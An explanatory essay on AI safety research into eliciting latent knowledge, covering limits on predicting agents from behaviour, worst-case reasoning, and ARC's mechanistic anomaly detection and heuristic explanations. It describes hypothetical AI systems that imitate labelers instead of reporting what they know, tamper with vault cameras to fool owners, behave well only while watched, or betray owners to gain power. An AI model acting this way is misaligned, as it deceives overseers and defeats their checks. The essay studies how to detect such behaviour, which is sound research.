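Lemma 1 shows that two agents can behave alike in training and differently afterwards, but it doesn't measure how much an agent's behavior in one setting reveals about its behavior in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate this for an agent that always takes the decision it believes is best. Their paper isn't an independent check on the impossibility result, since Richens and Everitt also worked on the 2026 paper, but it differs in what it treats as uncertain. For most of their results, Bellot and colleagues assume that an observer knows the agent's goal and knows that the agent correctly predicts what each decision will do in the training environment. The observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen in other environments.

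Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in a population with five equally common types of patient, whose blood pressure is naturally at one of two levels. Doctors then use it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Models A and B are two sets of beliefs the AI might have about these patients. Each cell gives the outcome under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

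| Patient type | Natural level | Outcome in training | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | 0 | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
| 3 | 0 | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| 4 | 1 | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 5 | 0 | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
| Share with good outcomes | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

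The models match for patients whose blood pressure is naturally at level 1, because the drug changes nothing for them. They differ for everyone else, and no patient in the training data shows which model is right. For patients on the drug, an AI with model A would choose treatment 1 and an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, although both would have chosen treatment 1 in training.

Behavior still narrows the range somewhat. The smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have over treatment 0 in the AI's beliefs is

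*P*₁(level 1, good) + *P*₀(level 1, bad) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

where *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the frequencies seen in training under each treatment. A similar calculation gives 0.8 as the largest. With no data the range would run from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the range lies entirely on one side of zero, and here it doesn't.

The result could be different in a population where level 1 was common. With invented frequencies of 0.9 and 0.6, the smallest advantage would be 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and the observer could be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0. An observer can therefore infer more from past behavior when the new situation was already common in training. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range further.

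An observer can predict less when the change is only vaguely specified. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that some mechanism has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital where 90% of patients have level 1 instead of 40%, and it learns that figure but not the cause. Under their bounds, treatment 1's advantage could then be anywhere from about −0.55 to 1.

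Some beliefs stay almost entirely hidden even in the training environment. One is what the agent thinks would have happened to the same person in a different demographic group. If the average outcome is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent could believe that a different group would have changed the average by anything from −0.7 to 0.3.

Friedl and colleagues also consider an agent with a goal of its own that only resembles the intended one, which is closer to the simulator's position. Suppose that in training, at least 90% of the outcomes that are good by the intended measure are also good by the agent's. The believed advantage of treatment 1 for patients on the drug could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the goals are related, the range is again −1 to 1. The calculation uses the correlation between the goals only in training and allows for any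 relationship afterwards, although they describe the analysis as limited to goals that remain correlated with the intended one when the environment changes.

For the vault, the main problem is that tampering no labeler could detect rarely, if ever, appears in the labeled episodes. As a situation's frequency in training approaches zero, both frequencies in the formula above do too, and the bound falls to −1, where past behavior is uninformative.

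An observer can therefore fail in two ways. In the medical example, the observer knows the AI's goal but not its beliefs about patients on the drug. In the proof of Theorem 5.2, the agent's beliefs can be entirely accurate, but the developers still don't know whether it will report them.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 covers only indifferent strategies. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, *for all the developers know*, its algorithm may output either. Suppose gradient descent produced the honest code checker every time, but nobody had a reason to expect this. The strategy would still count as indifferent. The word "may" in the theorem would then describe the developers' ignorance, and there might be no real chance of failure. If the developers later found a sound argument that training selects the honest agent, the theorem would no longer apply.

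This makes the result less dramatic than the paper's title. If a strategy may output any agent with a perfect score, and the simulator has a perfect score, then of course the strategy may output the simulator. Christiano and colleagues had already made the main points of Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 informally in 2021. The formal version is useful mainly because it lists the premises, so readers can ask which premise a proposed solution breaks.

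One of the theorem's premises is that the evaluator makes mistakes on some inputs outside the training data. The theorem therefore still applies to a strategy that improves the evaluator with better labels and AI assistance, as long as some tampering still fools the improved evaluator.

The abstract of the 2026 paper claims that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior produces an honest agent with certainty. This is broader than the theorem, which assumes that developers are indifferent. Inductive bias can make that assumption false. A training process could receive only scores for behavior and still favor simpler networks, and if developers could show that honest networks are simpler, they would no longer be indifferent. Some researchers argue that real training does favor honesty in this way.

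Developers can also use information about the network's internals. ARC's penalties on complexity, computation time and late-computed variables fall outside the theorem because they depend on how a reporter arrives at its answer. Christiano and colleagues turned to such penalties after their strategies for better data failed and they concluded that they needed "some kind of regularizer or inductive bias" to get the direct translator. The theorem supports that conclusion but gives no reason to think that any particular regularizer will work. Inspection also has general limits. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property, though a procedure might still work on the networks that people train.

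Ontology mismatch is a separate obstacle. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the true diagram, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The theorem would then not apply to a method that read the agent's belief about *Y* directly from its internals. But they acknowledge that without this assumption, an honest answer is hard even to define, since the agent's model may contain nothing that corresponds to *Y*.

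## Whether a counterexample must be realistic

Under ARC's rules, the breaker can defeat a strategy with a counterexample in which the predictor is something as unlikely as one enormous Bayes net. Someone who wants an honest AI system next year could reasonably ask why such a counterexample matters to them.

### Planning for the worst

Christiano and colleagues mainly fear that a method will stop working soon after AI systems pass human ability. Experiments on weaker systems might give no clear warning until shortly before then. If AI were also improving fast, researchers would have little time to find a replacement.

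Christiano and colleagues also think the standard makes research faster. People can try many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one, and they can study a predictor far stronger than any existing model just by describing it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a worst-case method, if one exists, might be easier to find than one that only works in practice, because researchers can work with small, simple examples and a strict requirement leaves fewer ideas to search through.

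That sounds backwards, and in one sense it is. If *f*(*θ*, *x*) is how well method *θ* does in case *x*, then

min over *x* of *f*(*θ*, *x*) ≤ average over *x* of *f*(*θ*, *x*).

As a commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* pointed out, any method good enough in its worst case is also good enough on average. Worst-case methods therefore can't be more common than methods that work on average. Some methods work only on average, such as one that scores 1 in 99 cases and 0 in the hundredth, for an average of 0.99. Worst-case methods could still be easier to look for, because a researcher can discard an idea after one bad case without working out how common that case is.

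### Why a Bayes net is a fair test

Christiano and colleagues also defend the Bayes-net case with an argument that someone who rejects ARC's rules might accept. They expect a real network to mix many ways of thinking, such as rough heuristics, deduction and learning that happens inside the network. Something like Bayes-net inference is probably one of them, at least for some parts of the world, so a method for real networks would have to handle it. They had also tried other simple cases, including deduction in propositional logic, and found that similar counterexamples applied.

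"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" adds that it would be strange for a reporter to work on messy, realistic predictors but fail on a tidy one, where it is at least clear what an honest reporter would do. If anything, the report expects messiness to make honesty harder. Messiness could still change when a method fails. The report gives the caricature of a method that works on Bayes nets with up to 10⁹ parameters and on a messy AI with up to 10¹².

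This last part of the defense is the easiest to doubt because it assumes that simplifying the predictor removes only difficulties. Simplifying might also remove something that helps. For instance, a network trained on human writing might form compact versions of human concepts because it needs them to predict what people write. A breaker who builds a Bayes net by hand can leave those concepts out.

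### Different reasons to assume the worst

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. One is that something is *optimizing against you*. If ten people check the plans of an AI system with a harmful goal, the system will look for a harmful plan they would miss, so you can't rely on such plans being rare.

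Training is different because gradient descent isn't an adversary. It may still produce a dangerous model if most of the models it could find are dangerous. But Shlegeris reasons that if half of them are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. A dangerous model that training almost never finds poses little threat, because a model can do harm only if someone trains it.

In the SmartVault, the search through action sequences selects plans that get good answers from the reporter and produce good footage. Suppose one plan in a billion involves tampering that the reporter would miss. A search through a trillion plans would come across about a thousand of them, so such plans can't be dismissed as unlikely. But nothing in the set-up searches for the predictor that is hardest to translate. Gradient descent selects the predictor for accurate forecasts and the reporter for answers that match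 the labels. Showing that this could produce an untranslatable predictor or a human simulator doesn't establish how often it would.

ARC therefore needs another reason to assume the worst about the predictor, and Shlegeris describes a suitable one. Cryptographers design systems as if an eavesdropper read every message. They know this usually isn't true, but a system that is private under that assumption is also private when nobody is listening. If they fail, they learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers out some other way. Someone who reasons like this can admit that a case is far-fetched and work on it anyway. In Shlegeris's description, they also say that nobody has yet convinced them that the assumption makes the problem impossible.

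Another argument for pessimistic assumptions depends on where effort does the most good. Suppose the chance *P* of catastrophe follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as alignment research advances. The curve's steepness is then proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.01 when *P* is 1% or 99%. The same small advance therefore reduces *P* about 25 times as much at 50% as at either extreme. On this argument, researchers who think catastrophe unlikely should prepare for worlds worse than they expect, and those who think it likely should prepare for better ones. It therefore supports pessimistic assumptions only for people who are already fairly optimistic. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* added that the number of other people working on each kind of world matters too.

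Small risks can add up too. Shlegeris thinks a terrorist is unlikely to join a team of data labelers and poison the data for a powerful AI, but he guesses there are a hundred equally plausible stories. If each independently had a 1% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

Shlegeris credits the researcher Mary Phuong with dividing these reasons into reasons to *believe* that things will go badly and reasons to *work* on the worlds where they do. ARC's giant Bayes nets belong to the second group, so it is a misreading to cite them as forecasts of what trained networks will do.

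### Methods that might have worked

One objection to the worst-case standard is that it rejects good methods. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* expected that "most worst-case assumptions make the problem entirely impossible", but was more hopeful that assumptions grounded in experiments would keep holding as systems improved, perhaps "all the way to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The worry has a mathematical basis in machine learning's "no free lunch" theorems. Averaged over every possible world, no learning method predicts better than any other, so nobody can guarantee good predictions in the worst one.

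Another commenter replied that this depends on the goal. No method can predict well in every world, but low *regret* in every world is a sensible aim, because regret compares a method only with the best that anyone could have done. ELK resembles this second aim, because the reporter only has to pass on what the predictor has learned. If a world is so chaotic that the predictor learns nothing, there is no latent knowledge to report. This answers the general argument for impossibility, but it doesn't show that honest reporting is possible in every case.

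The commenters also disagreed about whether the worst case is a simple assumption, since someone has to choose which parts of a situation go badly. ARC assumes that the predictor may work in almost any way, but that the labels contain no errors and the AI assistants are honest. A different choice could make the problem harder or easier.

It also matters which part of a case is unlikely. Suppose a builder proved that, however the predictor worked, training had only a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing a dishonest reporter, where *n* is the number of parameters. With a million parameters, that is a decimal point followed by more than 300,000 zeros. A breaker could still describe a training run that produced one. But the builder is allowed to argue that training would find the honest reporter, and ARC already ignores the reporter that says "banana" in 2022, so the proof should presumably count as a win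 for the builder.

Christiano and colleagues noticed two beliefs among people who expect things to turn out well in practice. Some think ELK will be easy even for extremely capable systems, so the hard cases will never come up. Others think people can get by with weaker systems, which they can supervise piece by piece, until those systems have helped solve the problem. Worst-case research is useful on either view because it identifies failures that developers should look for.

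### What the limit on computation contributes

ARC's counterexamples may depend a good deal on the requirement that a strategy be competitive. The one against AI help works only because the computing budget runs out before people have learned everything the predictor knows. Other cases might defeat the strategy even with an unlimited budget, but nobody needed to describe them because this one was enough. The strategy would also still need honest assistants and people able to learn whatever the predictor knows. If it had both, the counterexample would show that honesty requires a lot of computation, but not that it is impossible.

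It matters a lot whether a strategy makes the reporter or the predictor harder to train. Suppose that training the predictor takes 100 units of compute and training the reporter takes 10. Doubling the compute for the reporter raises the total from 110 to 120, which a developer might accept. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could be much worse, because it might lose the concepts that made it good at predicting.

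The limit on computation is meant to address the risk that somebody would otherwise deploy a dishonest system that needs less computation. But Christiano and colleagues don't have to assume that governments and companies will never cooperate. Shlegeris says that much of the motivation for seeking competitive methods is again like the cryptographer's, since a method that needs little extra computation works whether or not anyone cooperates. So the limit is a second worst-case assumption, this one about people, and someone could reject it while keeping the one about the predictor.

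### One counterexample, three standards

A very large predictor defeats a penalty on complexity because its translator is longer than a human simulator. Whether this counterexample rules out the penalty depends on how realistic a counterexample must be.

| Standard | What the breaker must show | Does the case defeat the penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent | Such a predictor could exist | Yes |
| Plausible | Gradient descent could well produce one | Undecided |
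| Observed | Someone has trained one and shown that its translator is longer | Not on the evidence ARC gave in 2021, which was all on paper |

A counterexample can be coherent even though the world is finite. Christiano and colleagues conceded that a predictor can't keep adding layers of physics forever, but the breaker only needs a world rich enough that the translator takes more bits to specify than the human simulator, say 6 million rather than 5 million. To defeat the counterexample on these grounds, the builder would have to show that the predictor reaches its limit before that point, and the size of the universe alone doesn't show this. In the Game of Life version, the breaker can make the grid and its objects as large as necessary.

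The verdict changes if the counterexample must also be plausible for a trained network. Christiano and colleagues consider a deep mismatch about physics useful to picture but don't think it very likely. If one did arise, they expect that human science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with gradient descent and that the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out, so this example is one of the least worrying.

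Christiano and colleagues put more weight on messy mismatches, citing existing systems. In 2021, people who looked inside large language models recognized some of the computation but couldn't make sense of much of the rest. Christiano and colleagues thought the models might mostly use human concepts that nobody had located yet, but might also do some of their computation in alien ways with no short explanation. If the human concepts are there in compact form, the translator could stay short while the rest of the network grew. The verdict on a strategy then depends on what training favors, and describing another possible predictor won't settle it.

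Requiring that a counterexample be observed favors the builder over the breaker. Anyone who finds a short reporter that answers honestly has shown that translation is at most that long, at least for the questions they tested. The breaker would have to show that no short translator exists, and failing to find one isn't enough, because the search may have been poor. Even a network that fitted the counterexample perfectly could therefore be hard to recognize.

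These verdicts are compatible because they apply to different claims. A developer who says that a complexity penalty will work on every future system has to address the coherent case, but one who wants to use the penalty on a particular network can set that case aside, given good evidence that this network's concepts are easy to translate. That evidence might not apply to the next network.

### Whether the model believes anything

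Everything so far assumes that the predictor has a belief to report. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would justify that assumption for large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. They reject one argument that LLMs can't have beliefs, which is that they are only trained to predict text. The training objective doesn't determine how a system achieves it. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but we still track the truth about some things.

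But they don't conclude that language models have beliefs. They propose four standards that something inside a model should meet, at least to some degree, before it is helpful to call it a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it respects logic and survives rephrasing. A model that holds that Paris is in France shouldn't also hold that Paris is not in France.
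- **Uniformity:** people can read it in the same way across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing output. If someone altered the model internally so that it represented "umbrellas keep people dry" as false, it should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

No single standard is enough. On well-established facts, "true" matches "true and easy to check online", so an accurate probe could be detecting either. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes scoring over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% accuracy on sentences containing "not". They also cite, as weak evidence against uniformity, Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein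 accept that language models may contain nothing that meets all four standards.

Narrow ELK doesn't need all four criteria. ARC's main sign that a predictor knows something is a feature that tracks it and helps lower the loss, which amounts to accuracy and use for one question at a time. A predictor that tracked photographs in one way and diamonds in another would do badly on uniformity, but it would still know about the photograph over the lens if its forecast depended on it. The counterexample therefore stands, though the builder's job gets harder because a translator that works for photographs may not work for diamonds.

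A counterexample can also be doubtful because it relies on a poor human concept. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think miasma (bad air) causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fell ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, since something real explains the pattern. If a poisoner had the guest list, the AI should say that miasma wasn't the cause. But they wouldn't accept a counterexample about miasma, because the concept isn't detailed enough to make the right answer unambiguous. They also admit that they have no precise account of what a translation between the AI's concepts and human ones should do, or even of why one should exist. They work with cases in which the honest answer is obvious.

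Sometimes we are unsure what a model believes only because we don't know where in the model to look. To protect the diamond, an AI might keep track of what a thief believes, what a guard believes, and what another very capable AI would believe if it had the same sensors. The other AI's beliefs would nearly always match its own, so a reporter could learn to read those instead and still do well in training. A reporter that doesn't reveal the AI's own belief has failed at narrow ELK. The standard of use could in principle tell the two apart, because altering the AI's own belief about the diamond should change its forecasts, while altering its model of an observer who isn't there mostly shouldn't.

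It is harder to say what a system believes if it consists of several specialized parts that disagree. A reporter might do well in training by copying whichever part usually prevails, but when that part is overruled, there may be no fact about what the whole system believed. Restricting ELK to clear questions doesn't help, because "Is the diamond in the vault?" is already clear. The reporter still satisfies narrow ELK, which rules out only answers that the model *unambiguously* knows are worse. The objection therefore doesn't affect ARC's counterexamples, because in those the model plainly knows better. It does make a solution less valuable, since the owner could have a reporter that meets every condition of narrow ELK and still learn nothing useful about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues are content to leave such disputes for later, and expect research on ELK to have advanced a lot by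 the time anyone has to argue about whether a model really knew.

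## ARC's attempt to test for honesty through explanations of a model

By late 2022, ARC had mostly stopped looking for a penalty that would make training prefer the direct translator. It had turned to the approach that Christiano and colleagues liked best in 2021, asking why a pattern holds. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies this approach without training a reporter to answer questions. The owner collects cases in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is in the vault, and an algorithm works out why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases. When the forecast for a new plan also shows a diamond, the algorithm checks whether the same reason accounts for it and flags the plan if it doesn't.

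ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look normal, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual.

Suppose the predictor simulates light and atoms. In the collected cases, the picture stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps reflecting off the same arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The original explanation doesn't apply here because it relied on the atoms staying put.

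A human simulator would miss the swap, but the detector could catch it because it doesn't predict what people would believe. People's judgments matter only when the owner assembles the clean cases, so the method doesn't reward imitating people's mistakes.

### What a heuristic explanation is

The method needs a precise notion of what it means to explain a model's behavior. ARC wants a *heuristic explanation*, a formal account of why the model behaves as it does, which further information could overturn. ARC doesn't ask for a proof, because nobody expects to prove from a network's weights that it will forecast stable diamonds. A heuristic explanation starts from the presumption that different parts of the computation are independent, and its estimate changes when someone points out a connection between them.

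Mathematicians already reason informally in this way. They expect there to be infinitely many twin primes, such as 11 and 13, though nobody has proved it, because primes thin out at a known rate and nothing suggests that *n* being prime stops *n* + 2 from being prime. ARC's underlying conviction, the *no-coincidence principle*, is that whenever such reasoning gives the wrong answer, some structure accounts for the error.

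The explanation has to concern the model's weights and inputs. "Training made the model forecast accurately" is true, but it would explain footage of a real diamond and of a fake equally well. People don't have to understand the explanation, which could be as large as the network. It must account for nearly all of the pattern in the clean cases. An algorithm must also be able to find the explanation with a reasonable amount of computation and check whether it applies to a new case.

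### Finding a glider without knowing what one is

*Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 2022) works through an example in Conway's Game of Life. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Some scientists who don't know the rules of the game have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive. A glider that crosses A and then B reaches B 4 × 25 = 100 steps after A.

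Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this happen on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B, and call it a "glider" without knowing what it is made of.

They then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings. Suppose that the model fills a grid at random with 10% of cells alive, applies the rules for 1,000 steps, and outputs what the sensors would report. The scientists can inspect this computation, though they don't know how it corresponds to the world. Christiano's search for an explanation goes as follows:

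1. **Presume that all cells are independent.** If 10% are alive at the start, about 5% are alive after one step and under 1% after two. This account gives no connection between A and B, so it predicts the pattern on only 0.0001% of steps.
2. **Add a chain of events that would produce the pattern.** There is about a 0.004% chance per cell that the starting grid contains a glider there. The cells in its path will probably be empty, and by the rules it will then cross A and, 100 steps later, B. The prediction rises to about 0.004%.
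3. **Turn the explanation into a test.** When A and B fire in a new case, check whether a glider appeared in the model's grid and whether its path was clear.

The prediction is still less than half the observed rate, partly because it ignores gliders that form after the start. Christiano keeps the prediction crude so that the steps are easy to follow. A program can run the test by checking cells in the model, even if the scientists never learn what a glider looks like.

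In the vault, the diamond takes the place of the glider. The owner doesn't have to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or translate it into human terms, the step where many earlier proposals failed. The explanation should pass through the predictor's representation of the diamond, whatever form it takes, because that representation makes the diamond appear in the predicted camera footage.

### Leaving parts of the explanation out

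A full explanation will also cover rare causes of the pattern. Christiano imagines that an "acorn", another small arrangement of cells, occasionally sets off both sensors as it grows. If the explanation includes acorns, an acorn will count as normal. Theft could count as normal too, because a good predictor gives tampering a small probability even if nobody tampered with anything in the clean cases.

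ARC's remedy is to check every part of the explanation that would be good enough by itself, and to flag a new case if *any* of those parts fails to account for it. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation between the sensors, acorns account for the other 0.01%, and the scientists accept any explanation that accounts for at least 99.9%.

| Explanation | Share of correlation explained | Good enough? | Accounts for a new glider? | Accounts for a new acorn? |
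|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gliders and acorns | 100% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gliders only | 99.99% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acorns only | 0.01% | No | No | Yes |

A new glider passes because both of the good-enough explanations cover it, but a new acorn fails because the scientists can drop acorns from the explanation and still account for almost everything they saw. In 2021, ARC hoped that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough to exclude such cases, but Christiano doesn't think this always works.

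A threshold that is too loose can cause false alarms. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep diamonds stable and the owner may leave out a billionth of the explanation, the explanation can omit any one of those mechanisms, and the detector will flag ordinary diamonds. ARC considers these false alarms manageable because the owner can set a stricter threshold.

A more serious problem arises if the detector can use any explanation. For any new case, it could pick a combination of cells that is alive in that case but was rarely alive in training, and use an explanation that covers only cases without that combination. This explanation would account for nearly all the training data but fail on the new case, so the detector would flag everything. Christiano hopes to prevent this by starting from one explanation and only removing parts of it. If the original explanation never mentioned those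 cells, no part of it should depend on them. He calls this plausible, but whether it works depends on a definition of "part" that ARC didn't have.

### A stolen diamond with the usual explanation

Commenters on *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* soon questioned whether the owner could learn anything about the diamond from an explanation of the forecast. For the clean cases, the detector has only an account of how certain circuits turned certain inputs into a forecast of a diamond, not an account of the diamond being in the vault and the camera working. Some circuits might act as if objects stay where they are on all the training cases, but on a new plan keep forecasting a diamond after a thief has taken it. The usual circuits would still account for the forecast, so the detector would raise no alarm.

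Checking parts of the explanation should help here. One explanation can cover both the clean cases and the theft without causing a problem, as long as another good-enough explanation covers the clean cases but not the theft. This requires the theft to depend on something in the computation that ordinary cases don't need, because otherwise there would be nothing to leave out of the explanation.

Christiano doubted that this could happen. He argued, as ARC originally had, that a predictor that correctly forecasts the image of a fake or a photograph must have some trace of that object in its computation. If the predictor is wrong about what the camera will show, the developers can train it on the real footage. He asked for a concrete counterexample, allowing the predictor to work as strangely as anyone liked, but couldn't find one himself. He conceded that nobody could settle the question without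 a better definition of an explanation.

Another commenter called the approach unfalsifiable, arguing that no counterexample could exist because the usual explanation fails by definition if the predictor knows that the diamond is gone. Christiano replied that the approach could fail because there might be no suitable notion of explanation, no way to test whether one applies, or no efficient way to find one.

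Christiano also described what evidence against the method would look like, using a test for prime numbers. A number *n* passes if *x*ⁿ and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *x*, but so do a few other numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The primes and these exceptions pass through quite different mechanisms, which mathematicians happen to have an efficient way to tell apart. He asked for any case where two mechanisms clearly differ but no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. A breaker with such a case could design a predictor around it.

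### Novel ways of protecting the diamond

The method could also raise false alarms. Suppose no thief ever appeared in the clean cases, and the AI now stops one with an ingenious defense. The diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering. The equivalent in the Game of Life is a glider gun, a structure that emits a stream of gliders. These gliders are real, but the explanation covers only gliders that came from the random starting grid. Christiano writes that a detector that rejects them could still be useful but wouldn't solve ELK.

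Christiano hopes to use a second sensor to find the *latest common cause* of both sensors' readings. For example, the diamond might sit on a pressure plate in view of the camera. If the diamond is there, its presence explains both readings, however it stayed safe. If the AI faked the picture and separately put a weight on the plate, the algorithm could explain each reading without explaining why they agree. But nobody has worked out in general what it means to explain a correlation in a single case, and Christiano isn't sure the idea will work.

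*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (David Matolcsi, 2025) discusses another proposal, which is to delete half of the actions in a plan and check whether the sensors then disagree. Deleting half of an honest plan may let the thief get the diamond, but the camera and the plate will both show that it is gone. Deleting half of a tampering plan may leave only one of them still showing a diamond. Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that this test can also incriminate an honest AI, a problem ARC had no solution to. If a thief attacks every camera and the AI defends them all, deleting half of its actions leaves half of the cameras compromised.

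### Explaining what barely affects performance

By October 2024, ARC had made heuristic explanations the foundation of a larger plan. In *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Jacob Hilton describes two main uses for them. One is mechanistic anomaly detection, mainly for ELK. The other is *low probability estimation*, estimating how often a model would do something disastrous without having to find an input that makes it do so. A commenter objected that ARC had given little evidence that a theory built on independence assumptions could explain neural networks in general. In reply, ARC defended the search for some mathematical notion of explanation but admitted that it had focused too much on one version.

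Matolcsi's main doubt is about where an algorithm that looks for explanations should spend its effort. Some facts about a network have no deeper explanation within the network. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the algorithm has to accept this as a brute fact. But if it may also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, a model that behaves well only while it is being watched will pass the test.

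An algorithm that always looks for deeper explanations has the opposite problem. A model might predict that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. If the algorithm is rewarded for deriving both from gravity, it could use far more computation on physics than it took to train the model. It might run out of compute before it reached anything dangerous.

One commenter replied that training already solves this problem. Gradient descent somehow determines which facts a network memorizes and which it derives from others, so a search for explanations with a similar objective could make the same choices. Matolcsi answered that training can do this because it optimizes performance, but a hidden plan to misbehave may have almost no effect on performance. Suppose a model misbehaves on one input in ten million. An explanation that omits this is wrong about one input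 in ten million, and so is one that omits an equally rare but harmless quirk. The objective has to make the algorithm explain the plan without also making it explain every quirk, and Matolcsi doesn't see how it could.

Matolcsi also questions whether betrayal would count as an anomaly. A model that wants power might behave well in training and later betray its owners for the same reason, to gain power. In 2022, ARC hoped to distinguish the two by what makes the model's outputs *vary*. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to be honest stays the same. During a betrayal, that decision changes. This might work if the model was perfectly honest throughout training, but Matolcsi notes that it may have been misbehaving in small ways all along.

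Someone at ARC replied that ARC's best near-term hope was a theory of explanation that works on neural networks at all, which would probably be useful for something. The same person later agreed with Matolcsi that any realistic use would have to deal with brute facts learned from data.

In 2026 a commenter who was "back at ARC" gave a fuller reply. The commenter is evidently Christiano, who had worked on AI for the US government and is now ARC's executive director. He says that ARC no longer plans to accept anything a network computes as an unexplained fact. For example, it should be possible to calculate from a chess-playing network how much less often it wins after losing its queen. Only facts about the outside data may go unexplained, and these should be as simple as possible. "Obama follows Barack" is simple. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself,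 so an algorithm that favors simple facts should search for an explanation of it.

Christiano also thinks ARC can avoid allocating effort among the things a network does. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole network, roughly as large as the network and built up during training. The explanation describes the structure that training created. The estimator handles unstructured details only when someone asks about them, by spending extra computation on the question. Someone still has to decide which facts about the outside data to include, and Christiano expects it will be enough to model whatever helps predict the training loss.

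This clearly answers Matolcsi's question about where to draw the line, but Christiano acknowledges that it makes the goal much more ambitious. If the algorithm has enough compute to explain everything, it no longer needs to prioritize the dangerous parts. The plan then depends on whether explaining a network takes about as much compute as training it, which Christiano considers a riskier assumption than the claim that explanations exist. Matolcsi doubts even that claim. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which says that certain grids of +1s and −1s exist at every size divisible by four. ARC looked for a simple reason why it should be true and couldn't find one.

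### Results on random networks

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets a more exact standard for a good explanation. To find a network's average output, people normally run it on many random inputs. With 1/*ε*² inputs, the expected squared error is *ε*² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that for every network with parameters *θ* there is an explanation π, at most proportional to the network in length, that lets an estimator *G* do at least as well in about the same time:

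(*G*(*θ*, π, *ε*) − average output)² ≤ *ε*² × variance of output.

ARC calls this the *matching sampling principle*. An explanation could pass trivially by just stating the average, so the full version requires it to help answer randomly chosen questions about the network.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is never to assume that unseen behavior resembles behavior already seen. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, an initial argument suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, because no argument yet shows that the other inputs behave like those hundred. Even if the network always outputs 1, the estimator needs an explanation of this before it can give an estimate of 1. ELK calls for the same caution about assuming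 that a model will behave on new inputs as it did in training.

Understanding structure can also make the probability of a rare event much easier to estimate. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. You would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this directly, but only about three million if you could use the structure to estimate each failure separately.

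ARC's most substantial test so far uses untrained networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of multilayer perceptrons (simple networks made of successive layers) with random weights. The method follows an approximate distribution of values from one layer to the next, without running the network on any input. ARC proved that for any fixed depth, the method outperforms sampling once the layers are wide enough. In a certain range of accuracy, sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to the width.

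The experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, or about 330,000 weights. In some cases the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimized the code. It did especially well on rare outputs, and could sometimes estimate a probability of one in a hundred million to within 30% using about as much arithmetic as a million samples would take. ARC also used its estimates to train a small network to copy another, but this didn't outperform ordinary training.

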